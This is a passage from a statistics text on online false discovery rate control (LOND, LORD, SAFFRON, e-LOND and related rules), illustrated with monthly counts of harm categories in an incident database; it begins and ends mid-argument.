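Javanmard and Montanari's proof for independent p-values bounds each test's contribution to the false discovery rate. If test *t* produces a false flag, the list then has at least |R_{t−1}| + 1 flags, so the false flag adds at most 1/(|R_{t−1}| + 1) to the false discovery proportion from then on. Given the number of earlier flags, the probability that test *t* produces a false flag is at most αγ_t(|R_{t−1}| + 1). Test *t* therefore contributes at most αγ_t, and the contributions of all tests sum to at most α.

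In *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2018) proved that LOND also controls the FDR under PRDS, the form of positive dependence that suffices for BH. They describe LOND as the first online procedure with that guarantee.

For arbitrary dependence, the analyst can use reshaped LOND, or r-LOND:

α_t = αγ_t · β_t(|R_{t−1}| + 1).

Here β_t is a reshaping function, which may differ from test to test. The usual choice, from BY, is β_t(*r*) = min(⌊*r*⌋, *t*)/ℓ_t, where ⌊*r*⌋ is *r* rounded down. Since |R_{t−1}| + 1 is a whole number no greater than *t*, this choice divides LOND's formula by ℓ_t. Javanmard and Montanari proved in 2015 that r-LOND with this choice keeps the FDR at or below α after any fixed number of tests, no matter how the p-values depend on one another. A bound on SupFDR, the expected value of the highest false discovery proportion ever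 reached, needs a separate proof.

The proof uses the same bands as before. Test *t* has at most *t* bands, each αγ_t/ℓ_t wide. A false flag in the *j*th band requires at least *j* − 1 earlier flags, so it adds at most 1/*j* to the false discovery proportion. Summing over the bands gives (αγ_t/ℓ_t) × ℓ_t = αγ_t, and summing over the tests gives at most α.

The table applies both rules to six categories, each with 4 expected incidents. The level α is 0.1 and the weights are γ_t = 1/(*t*(*t*+1)), which sum to 1.

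| Test | Incidents | p-value | γ_t | LOND level | LOND flag? | r-LOND level | r-LOND flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0081 | 1/2 | 0.0500 | Yes | 0.0500 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 1/6 | 0.0333 | No | 0.0222 | No |
| 3 | 11 | 0.0028 | 1/12 | 0.0167 | Yes | 0.0091 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0081 | 1/20 | 0.0150 | Yes | 0.0072 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 0.21 | 1/30 | 0.0133 | No | 0.0044 | No |
| 6 | 11 | 0.0028 | 1/42 | 0.0095 | Yes | 0.0029 | Yes |

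At test 4 both rules have two earlier flags. LOND's level is 0.1 × 1/20 × 3 = 0.0150. r-LOND's level is this divided by ℓ_4 = 2.083, or 0.0072. The p-value is 0.0081, so only LOND flags the test, though r-LOND comes close. Missing that flag also lowers r-LOND's later levels, because it has one fewer flag to count.

Alpha-spending tests each hypothesis at αγ_t, regardless of earlier results. Its level at test 6 is 0.0024, so it misses the last category, which r-LOND flags because of its two earlier flags. But r-LOND is more lenient only when |R_{t−1}| + 1 is larger than ℓ_t. This takes at least three earlier flags at test 24, and six at test 288, where ℓ is 6.24. With fewer flags, the analyst would be better off with alpha-spending, which also allows any dependence among the p-values.

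The band argument also bounds the FDR when an analyst uses ordinary LOND on dependent data. Without the division by ℓ_t, test *t* adds at most αγ_tℓ_t to the FDR. With the weights in the table, these terms sum to α × π²/6, so LOND at 0.1 has an FDR of at most 0.164 under any dependence. An analyst could therefore guarantee FDR control at 0.1 by running LOND at about 0.061. The bound depends on how fast the weights shrink. For weights proportional to 1/(*t* log² *t*), which Javanmard and Montanari used in their simulations, the sum is infinite and the argument gives no useful bound.

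Javanmard and Montanari also compared r-LOND with BY on measurements of 12,600 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. At a target of 0.05, BY flagged 459 genes and r-LOND flagged 203, all of them among the 459. Part of this difference arises because r-LOND has to decide on each gene without seeing the later ones.

The order of the tests also matters, because earlier tests get larger weights. In the table, the first category has a weight of 1/2 and the sixth has 1/42. An analyst who expects certain harms to rise can test them first, as long as the order does not depend on the counts. An analyst with no such expectation can give all 24 categories the same weight within each month and reduce the weights only from month to month.

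### LORD

LORD stands for "levels based on recent discovery". Javanmard and Montanari (2017), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, give three versions, and later researchers improved one of them into LORD++, now the usual form. Its level is

α_t = w_0γ_t + (α − w_0)γ_{t−τ_1} + α(γ_{t−τ_2} + γ_{t−τ_3} + …),

where τ_j is the test that produced the *j*th flag, and the sum includes only flags before test *t*. The weights must never increase from one test to the next.

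Each term is a part of the error budget that the analyst spreads over a sequence of tests. The analyst spreads the starting budget w_0 over all tests from the first onward. The first flag adds α − w_0 and each later flag adds α, and the analyst spreads each amount over the tests that follow that flag, starting again from the largest weight. The first flag adds less because the denominator of the false discovery proportion is 1 with either no flags or one flag, so the first flag does not raise the limit on the total budget.

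Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, explain that this keeps the sum of all levels used so far at or below α times the number of flags (or α if there are none). That sum is roughly an upper estimate of the number of false flags, so dividing it by the number of flags estimates the false discovery proportion. The proof that this controls the FDR requires the p-values of unchanged categories to be independent of one another and of all other p-values. It also requires the rule to be monotone, meaning that an extra flag never lowers a later level.

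### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD deducts the level α_t from the error budget for every test, including tests of categories that have really risen, although these cannot produce false flags. SAFFRON reduces this waste by deducting only when the p-value is above a cutoff λ, which the analyst chooses and usually sets to 0.5. The deduction is then α_t/(1 − λ), which is twice the level when λ = 0.5. An unchanged category with a uniform p-value exceeds that cutoff half the time, so the average deduction is the same as in LORD. A category that has risen usually has a low p-value, so testing it usually uses none of the budget.

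This balance fails for incident counts because they produce only certain p-values. In a category that expects four incidents, the p-value is 0.57 for four incidents and 0.37 for five. If the category's rate is unchanged, its p-value is above 0.5 about 63% of the time, and its test adds an average of 1.26 times its level to SAFFRON's estimate of false discoveries. If the rate has doubled, the test adds an average of only 0.2 times its level. At equal levels, SAFFRON's estimate is therefore lower than LORD's on average only if more than about a quarter of the categories have doubled. Setting λ just above 0.371, the p-value for five incidents, removes the excess for unchanged categories.

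ADDIS also discards p-values above a second cutoff η, usually 0.5, as if the tests had never taken place. Robertson and colleagues describe the basic idea as throwing away p-values above 0.5 and doubling the rest. This helps when many p-values are conservative, for example because some harms have become rarer than their baselines.

However, ADDIS requires null p-values to be "uniformly conservative", meaning that they remain valid after discarding and rescaling at any cutoff. P-values from Poisson counts do not meet this requirement. With a cutoff of 0.5, the p-value for nine incidents doubles from 0.0214 to 0.043. But only 37% of unchanged months have a p-value below 0.5, and among those the chance of nine or more incidents is 0.0214/0.371, or 0.058. The doubled p-value is therefore too small. The analyst could fix this by setting η at a p-value that the category can produce, but categories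 with different baselines would need different cutoffs.

The table summarises the rules. The last column gives the dependence under which a proof of FDR control exists.

| Rule | What a test costs | What a flag earns | Dependence covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-investing | α_t/(1 − α_t) if there is no flag | Usually α | Independence, for a monotone version; the original controls mFDR |
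| LOND | No running account; weights shrink with every test | αγ_t more at each later test | Independence or PRDS |
| r-LOND | As LOND, with levels divided by ℓ_t | αγ_t/ℓ_t more at each later test | Any dependence |
| LORD++ | α_t | α − w_0 for the first, then α | Independence, or positive local dependence |
| SAFFRON | α_t/(1 − λ) if the p-value exceeds λ | After the first, α | Independence, or positive local dependence |
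| ADDIS | α_t/(η − λ) if the p-value is between λ and η | After the first, α | Independence, with uniformly conservative null p-values |

### Local dependence and overlapping tests

Zrnic and colleagues study local dependence, in which a p-value may depend in any way on those of recent tests but is independent of older ones. This assumption falls between independence, which is too optimistic for incident data, and arbitrary dependence, which may be too pessimistic.

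Their solution gives each test a "conflict set" of earlier tests that are still running or that it may depend on. When setting the test's level, the analyst counts the tests in the conflict set against the error budget but assumes that none of them produced a flag. With this change, LORD and SAFFRON control the mFDR under local dependence.

Tests that are still running need this treatment even if the p-values are independent. Zrnic and colleagues simulated overlapping tests in which the analyst set each level with LORD and ignored any test that had not finished. With a target of 0.05, this controlled the FDR only when at least 40% of the hypotheses were non-null. The share of real rises in an incident database is probably far lower.

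In *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence*, Fisher (2022) extended the result from the mFDR to the FDR, on the added condition that the remaining dependence is positive in a sense similar to PRDS. The extension also covers alpha-investing, which is a special case of SAFFRON. In Fisher's simulations of 500 tests in batches of up to 50, the FDR stayed at or below the target for both LORD and SAFFRON in every setting.

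Fisher also gives a simple form of LORD for batches, which suits monthly monitoring. At the start of each month, the analyst takes α times the number of flags so far (or α if there are none), subtracts all the levels already used, and divides a fixed fraction of the remainder equally among the month's tests. With α = 0.1, 24 categories and a fraction of 0.24, each category's level is 0.001 in the first month. The second month's level is 0.00076 if the first month produced no flags, and (0.3 − 0.024) × 0.24/24, or about 0.0028, if it produced three.

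Fisher's guarantee requires the months to be independent and the categories within a month to be positively dependent. Positive dependence is doubtful because editors' time is limited. The mFDR guarantee requires only independence between months, but the way analysts estimate baselines can violate it. If each test compares the current month with the previous 12, tests up to 12 months apart use some of the same counts. The conflict set then covers a full year, and a flag cannot raise any level until 13 months later. With one fixed baseline period, every test of a category shares the same data, so the conflict never ends. Zrnic and colleagues note that their algorithms behave like alpha-spending when conflict sets are as large as possible.

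### Why LORD and SAFFRON fail under arbitrary dependence

LORD's budget calculation assumes that the probability of flagging an unchanged category is no higher than the average level at which it is tested. Dependence between p-values can violate this assumption even when each p-value is valid. Suppose that the next test's level is 0.05 if the previous test produced a flag and 0.01 otherwise, and that the previous test produces a flag 5% of the time. The average level is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.012. Now suppose that the next category is unchanged, but its p-value is below 0.05 in exactly those cases where the previous test produced a flag. The p-value is still uniform, but it produces a false flag 5% of the time, about four times the average level.

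SAFFRON has the same weakness. It also uses the share of low p-values to estimate how many categories have really changed. If a surge in press coverage lowers many p-values at once, the analyst can mistake it for real increases and deduct too little from the error budget.

LOND has this problem too, but the harmonic correction is enough to fix it there. LOND sets a high level only after many earlier flags, and the more flags there are, the less each false one adds to the false discovery proportion. In LORD, a single recent flag raises the level again, however many tests came before. The worst-case contributions of successive tests therefore need not shrink, and their sum is unbounded.

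Javanmard and Montanari's 2017 paper includes a modified LORD that allows any dependence among the p-values. Each test's level is ξ_t times the budget available after the latest flag. The factor ξ_t depends on the total number of tests so far, whereas the factor in ordinary LORD depends on the number since the last flag. If each flag earns b_0 and the starting budget is no larger than b_0, the FDR is at most the sum of b_0ξ_t(1 + log *t*) over all tests. The analyst must choose the factors ξ_t small enough to keep this sum at or below α. The logarithm has much the same effect as the harmonic number in r-LOND.

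Simulations suggest that typical failures are milder than the worst case. Robertson and Wason generated up to 1,000 test statistics with correlations of plus or minus 0.5 and set a target FDR of 5%. SAFFRON's FDR reached about 8% when roughly 5% of the hypotheses were non-null, but it stayed within the target under two other distributions of the true effects. LOND and all the versions of LORD stayed below the target. These results are reassuring about LORD, but they cover one simple pattern of correlation, and results on incident data could differ.

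The rules with a guarantee had little power in the same study. With 50 hypotheses, plain Bonferroni found more of the true effects than r-LOND or the modified LORD when fewer than 40% of the hypotheses were non-null. With 100 hypotheses, it found more when fewer than 25% were non-null. Bonferroni had the advantage of using the total number of tests, which must be known in advance, but an analyst who plans a single month or year of monitoring also knows that number.

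### Long streams without flags

In all these rules, the levels shrink while there are no flags. The next table shows how quickly this happens with a standard set of weights, which Javanmard and Montanari chose for LORD in their 2017 paper:

γ_t = 0.0772 × log(max(t, 2)) / (t e^√(log t)).

The target is 0.1 and LORD++ starts with a budget of 0.05. In the last row, test 288 has just produced the first flag.

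| Test | LOND level | r-LOND level | LORD++ level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 |
| 24, no flags | 0.00017 | 0.000046 | 0.000086 |
| 288, no flags | 0.000014 | 0.0000023 | 0.0000070 |
| 289, after one flag | 0.000028 | 0.0000045 | 0.0027 |

After a year without flags, r-LOND requires a p-value of about 0.000002. The first flag then roughly doubles the levels for LOND and r-LOND, while LORD++ returns to its starting level, which is nearly 400 times higher. This rapid recovery gives LORD++ more power in long streams, but it is also why the rule lacks a guarantee under arbitrary dependence. In a quiet database, LORD++ also needs a p-value below about 0.000007 for its first flag, so an analyst could wait a long time for the recovery.

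An analyst who knows the number of tests can avoid the decline by using equal weights. With 288 tests a year, LOND's level is always at least 0.00035. For r-LOND, the level at the last test would be 0.000056 if there had been no flags. Robertson and Wason found that setting a limit on the number of tests raised power considerably for LOND and LORD. But when the year ends, the analyst has no weight left and must start again with a new budget. As with monthly runs of BH, the guarantee covers each list separately. If nothing ever changes and the years are independent, the FDR of the combined list could reach 0.41 after five years of LOND at 0.1.

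Ramdas, Yang, Wainwright and Jordan, who developed LORD++ in 2017, proposed a less abrupt way to discount old flags. In their decaying-memory FDR, each flag, true or false, counts for less as more tests are run. If the weight falls by 1% with each test, a flag counts for about 79% after a month of 24 tests and 6% after a year. They wanted to address "alpha-death", when the budget is so low that the analyst can hardly flag anything, and "piggybacking", when many true flags build up a budget that permits a run of false ones later. Because older flags count for little, they permit few new errors.

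This criterion suits an analyst who cares mainly about recent alerts. It is less suitable for a published list of every harm ever flagged, because the limit no longer applies to the whole list. The proof also assumes independent p-values, so decaying memory does not address dependence between harm categories.

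## Online rules for e-values

To allow for arbitrary dependence, an analyst has to divide LOND's levels by a harmonic number when using p-values, but can leave them unchanged when using e-values. Xu and Ramdas introduced the e-value version as e-LOND, and researchers have since found ways to raise more flags under the same guarantee.

### Why the harmonic number disappears

An e-value test at level α_t flags a hypothesis when its e-value is at least 1/α_t, so a level of 0.05 means a threshold of 20. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2026), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, prove an FDR bound for any list of flags that is "self-consistent". A list R is self-consistent if every hypothesis *i* on it satisfies

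E_i ≥ 1 / (αγ_i|R|),

where |R| is the number of flags on the list. The longer the list, the less evidence each flag needs.

A false flag adds 1/|R| to the false discovery proportion. Let x = αγ_i|R|E_i, so that a flag requires x ≥ 1. The indicator 1{x ≥ 1} equals 1 if x is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is never larger than x. An unchanged category therefore adds at most

1{x ≥ 1} / |R| ≤ αγ_i|R|E_i / |R| = αγ_iE_i.

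Each unchanged category's e-value has a mean of at most 1, and the weights sum to at most 1. Adding up the contributions and taking expected values gives an FDR of at most α.

Dependence between the tests no longer matters once |R| cancels, because |R| is the only part of the expression that involves the other tests. This leaves a weighted sum of e-values, whose expected value is the weighted sum of their expected values whether or not the e-values are dependent.

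The same step fails for p-values because cancelling |R| leaves αγ_i/P_i, and 1/P_i has an infinite mean when P_i is uniform. With 24 equal weights and α = 0.1, only the thresholds 240, 120, 80 and so on down to 10 matter, so one can round 1/P_i down to the nearest threshold, or to zero if it is below 10. The rounded value has a mean of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/24, or about 3.78, which is the harmonic number that the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) correction divides by.

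Xu and Ramdas show that e-LOND can come arbitrarily close to the bound. Suppose none of the 24 categories has changed. Each has a 0.1/24 chance of an e-value of 240 and otherwise has an e-value of zero, and no two reach 240 together. Each e-value then has a mean of 1, and the chance of a false flag is 10%.

### e-BH, e-LOND and online e-BH

The e-value counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg is e-BH, which Wang and Ramdas published in 2022. For *K* e-values, the analyst finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* of them satisfy

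E_i ≥ K / (kα),

and flags the hypotheses that do. Like BH, it needs the complete list.

e-LOND decides on each hypothesis as it arrives, at the level

α_t = αγ_t(|R_{t−1}| + 1).

Online e-BH, which Fischer and colleagues introduce, also handles a growing list but can return to hypotheses that it passed over. After test *t*, the analyst finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* of the first *t* e-values satisfy

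E_i ≥ 1 / (kαγ_i),

and flags all of those. This *k* can never fall as the list grows, so the rule never withdraws a flag, whereas rerunning ordinary e-BH on the longer list could.

The table shows both rules applied to six categories with 4 expected incidents each, α = 0.1 and equal weights of 1/6. The e-values are likelihood ratios for a doubled rate.

| Test | Incidents | e-value | e-LOND threshold | e-LOND flag? | Online e-BH threshold after this test | Tests flagged by online e-BH so far |
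|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 37.5 | 60 | No | 60 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 0.29 | 60 | No | 60 | None |
| 3 | 12 | 75.0 | 60 | Yes | 30 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 37.5 | 30 | Yes | 20 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 18.8 | 20 | No | 15 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.59 | 20 | No | 15 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |

At test 1, the e-value of 37.5 is below 60, so neither rule flags it. After test 3, two e-values are at least 30, so online e-BH flags both tests. e-LOND never goes back to flag test 1, even though it flags test 4, which has the same count of 11. At test 5, four e-values are at least 15, so online e-BH flags that test immediately too.

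Online e-BH always flags everything e-LOND flags. In simulations of 1,000 hypotheses, Fischer and colleagues found that it had substantially more power than e-LOND when effects were weak, and a somewhat smaller advantage when they were strong. They argue that late flags do little harm because people rarely act on a hypothesis that a test did not flag. That seems right for a published list of harms that have risen, but a flag on a months-old count is much less useful for early warning.

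An analyst can also set a deadline for each decision. Fischer and colleagues give e-TOAD, an e-value version of a rule by Fisher, in which a hypothesis can gain a flag only until its deadline. It reduces to e-LOND if every deadline is immediate and to online e-BH if there are no deadlines. An end-of-quarter deadline would suit a quarterly review.

Xu and Ramdas also compared e-LOND with a version of LORD designed for local dependence, using 1,000 simulated hypotheses. LORD had more power when each test depended on few neighbours, but e-LOND overtook it once the dependence extended about 150 to 250 tests in each direction, with the exact point varying by effect size. A rolling 12-month baseline in the running example links tests up to 288 places apart, which favours e-LOND. However, the p-values in the simulation were built from e-values, so LORD might do better with sharper p-values.

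### OnlineFDR, StopFDR and SupFDR

An FDR guarantee means different things depending on when someone reads the list. OnlineFDR is the largest FDR over all times fixed in advance, such as the end of June. StopFDR is the largest FDR over all times that may depend on the data, such as the day of the first flag. SupFDR is the expected value of the highest false discovery proportion the list ever reaches.

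Suppose there is a 10% chance of a single false flag in the first month. If it occurs, 20 true flags follow in the second month. If not, the second month has a 10% chance of a single false flag. The FDR is 0.1 after one month and 0.1/21 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.095, after two, so the OnlineFDR is 0.1. But an analyst who publishes the list as soon as it contains a flag publishes only false flags with probability 0.1 + 0.09, so the StopFDR is 0.19.

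SupFDR can be higher than the FDR under any stopping rule. Suppose a list has one true flag and one false flag in March, and in April gains two more flags that are either both true or both false, with equal probability. The false discovery proportion is 0.5 in March and either 0.25 or 0.75 in April. The March data don't predict which it will be, so no stopping rule gives an FDR above 0.5. The highest proportion reached is 0.5 half the time and 0.75 otherwise, so the SupFDR is 0.625.

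In general,

OnlineFDR ≤ StopFDR ≤ SupFDR.

Fischer and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. If the StopFDR is at most α, the SupFDR is at most α(1 + log(1/α)), or 0.33 for α = 0.1. The probability that the false discovery proportion ever reaches a level *s* is at most α/*s*, since otherwise stopping at that moment would give an FDR above α. A probability also cannot exceed 1, so the expected maximum is at most

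∫₀^α 1 ds + ∫_α^1 (α/s) ds = α + α log(1/α).

For self-consistent lists of e-values, the SupFDR is at most α without this extra factor. The weighted sum of e-values in the proof does not depend on which list the analyst uses, so it bounds the false discovery proportion of every self-consistent list at once. The analyst may therefore choose among such lists after seeing the data. For example, the analyst could publish only tests 3 and 4 from the table, because both e-values reach 30, the threshold for a list of two. Publishing test 5 alone would not be valid, because its e-value is below 60, the threshold for a list of one.

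Online BH is the p-value version of online e-BH, with the condition P_i ≤ kαγ_i. It controls the OnlineFDR under PRDS, but Fischer and colleagues show that choosing when to stop can inflate its FDR even when all the p-values are independent. In their example, the unchanged categories come first, followed by a run of categories with obvious rises. Each obvious rise adds a true flag and loosens the threshold, so unchanged categories with fairly low p-values can also be flagged. If an analyst stops when the share of false flags peaks, the FDR is close to α(1 + log(1/α)) when α is small and the stream is long.

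The next table gives the guarantees that researchers have proved, for α = 0.1.

| Rule | Dependence | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| e-LOND, online e-BH, e-TOAD | Any | SupFDR at most 0.1 |
| r-LOND | Any | SupFDR at most 0.1 |
| LOND, online BH | PRDS | OnlineFDR at most 0.1 |
| LOND, online BH | Positive among unchanged categories | SupFDR at most 0.33 |
| LOND, online BH | Weakly negative among unchanged categories | SupFDR at most 0.55 |
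| Online BH, no more than 24 tests | Any | SupFDR at most 0.38 |
| LORD, SAFFRON | Independence | OnlineFDR at most 0.1 |

Weakly negative dependence means that unchanged categories are no more likely to have low p-values together than if they were independent. Incident data can mix negative and positive dependence, so only guarantees that hold under arbitrary dependence are safe to rely on.

### Closed e-LOND and donation e-LOND

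e-LOND is often stricter than its guarantee requires. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, give two improvements, closed e-LOND and donation e-LOND. Both control the SupFDR under arbitrary dependence and flag everything that e-LOND flags.

Closed e-LOND considers every set S of hypotheses that might be the unchanged ones. For each set it combines the e-values into

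E_S = Σ γ_{rank of i in S} E_i,

where the sum runs over the hypotheses in S and the rank is the hypothesis's place in S. The rule adds a flag only if, for every possible S, the share of flags that would be false is at most αE_S. One of these sets is the true one, and its combined e-value has a mean of at most 1, so the guarantee follows.

Closed e-LOND improves on e-LOND by using each hypothesis's rank within a set. A hypothesis that arrives tenth has a small weight under e-LOND, but under closed e-LOND it has the largest weight in any set where it comes first. Suppose the weights are 1/(*t*(*t*+1)) and the first two categories have 11 and 10 incidents. Both rules flag the first category, whose e-value of 37.5 exceeds the threshold of 20. The second has an e-value of 18.8. Its threshold is 30 under e-LOND and 10 under closed e-LOND, so only closed e-LOND flags it. With equal weights, the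 two rules make the same decisions.

Donation e-LOND transfers evidence from earlier tests to the current one. The proof for self-consistent lists adds up only the weights of unchanged categories, so the weights of categories that have risen go unused. Donation uses this slack by letting each earlier test give away up to 1 unit of its e-value, multiplied by its weight. A flagged test may give away only what it does not need to keep its own flag. With *r* = |R_{t−1}| + 1, the amount available is

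W_t = Σ_{flagged} γ_i min(E_i − 1/(αγ_i r), 1) + Σ_{not flagged} γ_i min(E_i, 1),

and the level is

α_t = αγ_t r / (1 − min(αrW_t, 1)).

In the six-category stream, donation e-LOND also flags tests 3 and 4. Before test 5, the tests with 11, 12 and 11 incidents can each donate the full 1/6, and the test with 4 incidents can donate 0.29/6, so W_5 is 0.549. This lowers the threshold from 20 to 20 × (1 − 0.1 × 3 × 0.549), or 16.7, and the rule flags test 5. In the two-category example for closed e-LOND, donation lowers the threshold only from 30 to 27 and misses the second category, so neither improvement is better in every case.

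Donation helps little in a database with few flags. The total W_t cannot exceed 1, so when α is 0.1, donation can lower the threshold by at most 10% before the first flag. If αrW_t reaches 1, which takes at least ten earlier flags at this α, the threshold is zero and the rule flags the next category whatever its count. An analyst would do well to ignore such a flag, because it results from unused error budget and is not evidence about the category.

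The improvements also differ in running time. Checking every set directly would take exponential time, but Xu and colleagues reduce closed e-LOND to about *t*² steps for the *t*th decision. Donation e-LOND takes about log *t* steps. In their tests with up to 3,000 hypotheses, closed e-LOND's running time grew from milliseconds to around an hour, while donation e-LOND's stayed in milliseconds. With 288 tests a year, either is practical for an incident database.

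To measure power, Xu and colleagues simulated 200 hypotheses, each with one normally distributed observation whose mean was 0 if the null was true and 3 otherwise. The correlation between two observations was 0.5 raised to the power of the distance between them, and zero beyond a distance of 100. They set the target at 0.1, used the weights 1/(*t*(*t*+1)) and averaged over 200 trials. Both improvements found more true effects than e-LOND, and the closed rule's lead over donation grew as true effects became more common. The weights fall quickly, which suits the closed rule. All the correlations were positive, so the simulation does not test the mixed dependence one would expect in incident data.

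Xu and colleagues also applied the rules to counts of New York taxi passengers, a standard test for anomaly detection in which annotators have marked periods such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. Inside the marked periods, e-LOND raised 8 flags, closed e-LOND raised 10, and donation e-LOND raised 16. This is encouraging for donation, but the comparison provides little information about false flags because the annotations are incomplete. The e-values were also only approximate, because the researchers estimated the likelihood ratios from the data without the extra steps needed for strict validity.

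Xu and Ramdas gain power in another way, by multiplying each threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. An e-value of 18.8 would then pass a threshold of 60 about 31% of the time. The FDR guarantee still holds, but two analysts with the same data could publish different flags, which would be hard to defend in public monitoring.

### Converting p-values to e-values

Some tests, such as Fisher's exact test, produce only a p-value. An analyst can convert it into an e-value with a calibrator, a function *f* that never increases as *p* rises and whose integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. If P is a valid p-value, *f*(P) is a valid e-value. A simple choice is *f*(p) = 1/(2√p), which turns the Poisson p-value of 0.0028 for 11 incidents into an e-value of 9.4.

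A calibrator designed for the thresholds in use does better. Xu and colleagues use

f_t(p) = 1 / (αγ_t ⌈max(pℓ_t/(αγ_t), 1)⌉) if p ≤ αγ_t t/ℓ_t, and 0 otherwise,

where ℓ_t is the harmonic number and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 24 equal weights, the last test of the month converts 0.0028 into 240/3, or 80. Applying e-LOND to these e-values gives exactly the decisions of r-LOND, so the harmonic correction is in effect the price of the conversion.

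Xu and Ramdas gave an earlier version of this formula without the cutoff. In this example, the resulting "e-value" would have a mean of nearly 2. Omitting the cutoff does no harm in e-LOND, because the extra small values can never produce a flag, but it could invalidate a donation.

Once r-LOND is a form of e-LOND, the same improvements apply. Donation r-LOND uses the level

α_t = (αγ_t/ℓ_t) × min(⌊r / (1 − min(αrW_t, 1))⌋, t),

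where W_t now comes from the converted e-values and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Because of the rounding, a small donation often changes nothing. At a target of 0.1, there must be at least two earlier flags before donation can raise a level at all. The closed version of r-LOND needs no such minimum, since it also benefits from ranks. In the simulations, both versions found more true effects than r-LOND.

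E-values avoid the harmonic correction, but they are not always more sensitive. Xu and Ramdas prove that e-LOND outperforms r-LOND when r-LOND's p-values are the inverse e-values, but a Poisson p-value is much smaller than the inverse of the likelihood ratio. To flag one of 24 categories at a target of 0.1, BY requires 12 incidents and e-BH with the doubled-rate e-value requires 14.

"Boosting" recovers part of this loss. Since e-BH uses only the thresholds 240, 120, 80 and so on, an e-value between two thresholds counts only as much as the lower one. If the null distribution is known, the analyst can multiply the e-values by a constant, as long as their mean under the null, after rounding down to a threshold, is still at most 1. For a Poisson count with a mean of 4, the constant can be as high as 2.13, which reduces the number of incidents required from 14 to 13. For a single month's count,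 converting the exact p-value is probably still better.

### e-GAI

e-LOND's weights stay the same whatever happens in the stream. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, let them respond to earlier decisions. Their main rule, e-LORD, sets

α_t = ω_t × (α − Σ_{j<t} α_j/(|R_{j−1}| + 1)) × (|R_{t−1}| + 1).

The expression in the first brackets is the remaining error budget, and ω_t is the fraction of it that the analyst uses on test *t*. The fraction rises after a test with no flag and falls after a flag. A flag adds nothing to the budget, unlike in LORD. A second rule, e-SAFFRON, deducts from the budget only for tests with small e-values.

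This flexibility requires conditional validity, meaning an unchanged category's e-value must have a mean of at most 1 given all earlier decisions. The proof multiplies each e-value by α_t/(|R_{t−1}| + 1). For e-LOND this ratio is the constant αγ_t, so an overall mean of at most 1 is enough. For e-LORD the ratio varies with earlier decisions, and the guarantee can fail if e-values tend to be high when the ratio is high.

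Incident data could easily violate this condition. If a flag on deepfakes prompts reporters and editors to look for voice-cloning scams, the e-value for scams could average 1 over all months but well above 1 in the months after such a flag. In that case, e-LOND would still be valid, but e-LORD might not be.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, with 500 hypotheses of which 40% were non-null, e-LORD detected 70% of the true effects and e-LOND detected 31%. Much of this gain probably comes from how the rules spread the budget. With the default settings, ω_t soon returns close to its starting value after a few flags, and e-LORD with a constant ω is the same as e-LOND with weights γ_t = ω(1 − ω)^(t−1). An analyst could choose these weights in advance and keep the guarantee under arbitrary dependence. e-LORD's power also depends heavily on the starting value. Zhang and colleagues recommend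 about one divided by the number of tests, and when they used one divided by the square root of that number, power fell to 22%.

On the taxi data, Zhang and colleagues report 47 discoveries for e-LORD and 33 for e-LOND. Xu and colleagues report 8 flags for e-LOND on the same data, presumably because the weights or other settings differed, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

### What arbitrary dependence still requires

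The guarantee for e-LOND and related rules holds however the e-values depend on one another, but the analyst must fix the weights in advance. Suppose an unchanged category has an e-value of 10 one month in ten and zero otherwise, which gives a mean of 1. If the analyst sets its weight to 1/12 in the months when the e-value is 10 and to zero otherwise, its average weight is 1/120. But the product of weight and e-value averages 1/12, ten times what the proof allows for that average weight. An analyst can make this error unintentionally, for example by giving more weight to subjects that were in the news last month. Fischer and colleagues show that weights may depend on earlier data if the e-value remains valid given that data.

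Every unchanged category must also have a valid e-value, even if earlier data led the analyst to test it. The e-value is not valid if the analyst looks at all 24 counts and tests only the highest. If nothing has changed and the categories are independent, the doubled-rate e-value of the highest count averages about 10.6, but a valid e-value would average at most 1.

For hypotheses that are themselves random, Xu and Ramdas prove the e-LOND guarantee under the condition

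E[E_t × 1{the chosen null hypothesis is true}] ≤ 1.

Testing a newly chosen category only on later incidents meets this condition if those incidents are independent of the ones that prompted the choice. The condition may fail if the editors notice a cluster and then search for more cases of the same kind. The search can raise the later count, and the e-value must allow for that.

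## Testing the same category again as reports accumulate

An incident database grows when editors define new harm categories, which adds hypotheses, and when they add incidents to existing categories, which adds data about old hypotheses. Online rules address the addition of new hypotheses. So far the analyst has treated new data as new hypotheses too, by testing a separate hypothesis about each category's monthly count, or 288 hypotheses a year.

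The alternative is to keep testing whether each category's recorded rate has been above 4 a month at any time since monitoring began. That leaves one hypothesis per category, 24 in total, and the evidence on each one changes every month. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (de Heide, 2026) uses "online" for hypotheses that keep arriving and "any-time" for evidence that keeps changing. Both happen in medical platform trials, where doctors add new treatments while still recruiting patients for the earlier ones.

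Testing the same hypothesis about a category across months lets moderate evidence add up. A category with 8 incidents every month has a monthly e-value of only 4.7, far below the 240 that e-BH requires for a single flag among 24 categories. After four months, the product of the e-values is 483, which exceeds that threshold.

### Multiplying e-values from month to month

That product is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the analyst stops. The decision to stop must follow a stopping time, a rule that uses only information available so far. With the doubled-rate e-value and *X* incidents in the first *n* months, the e-process is

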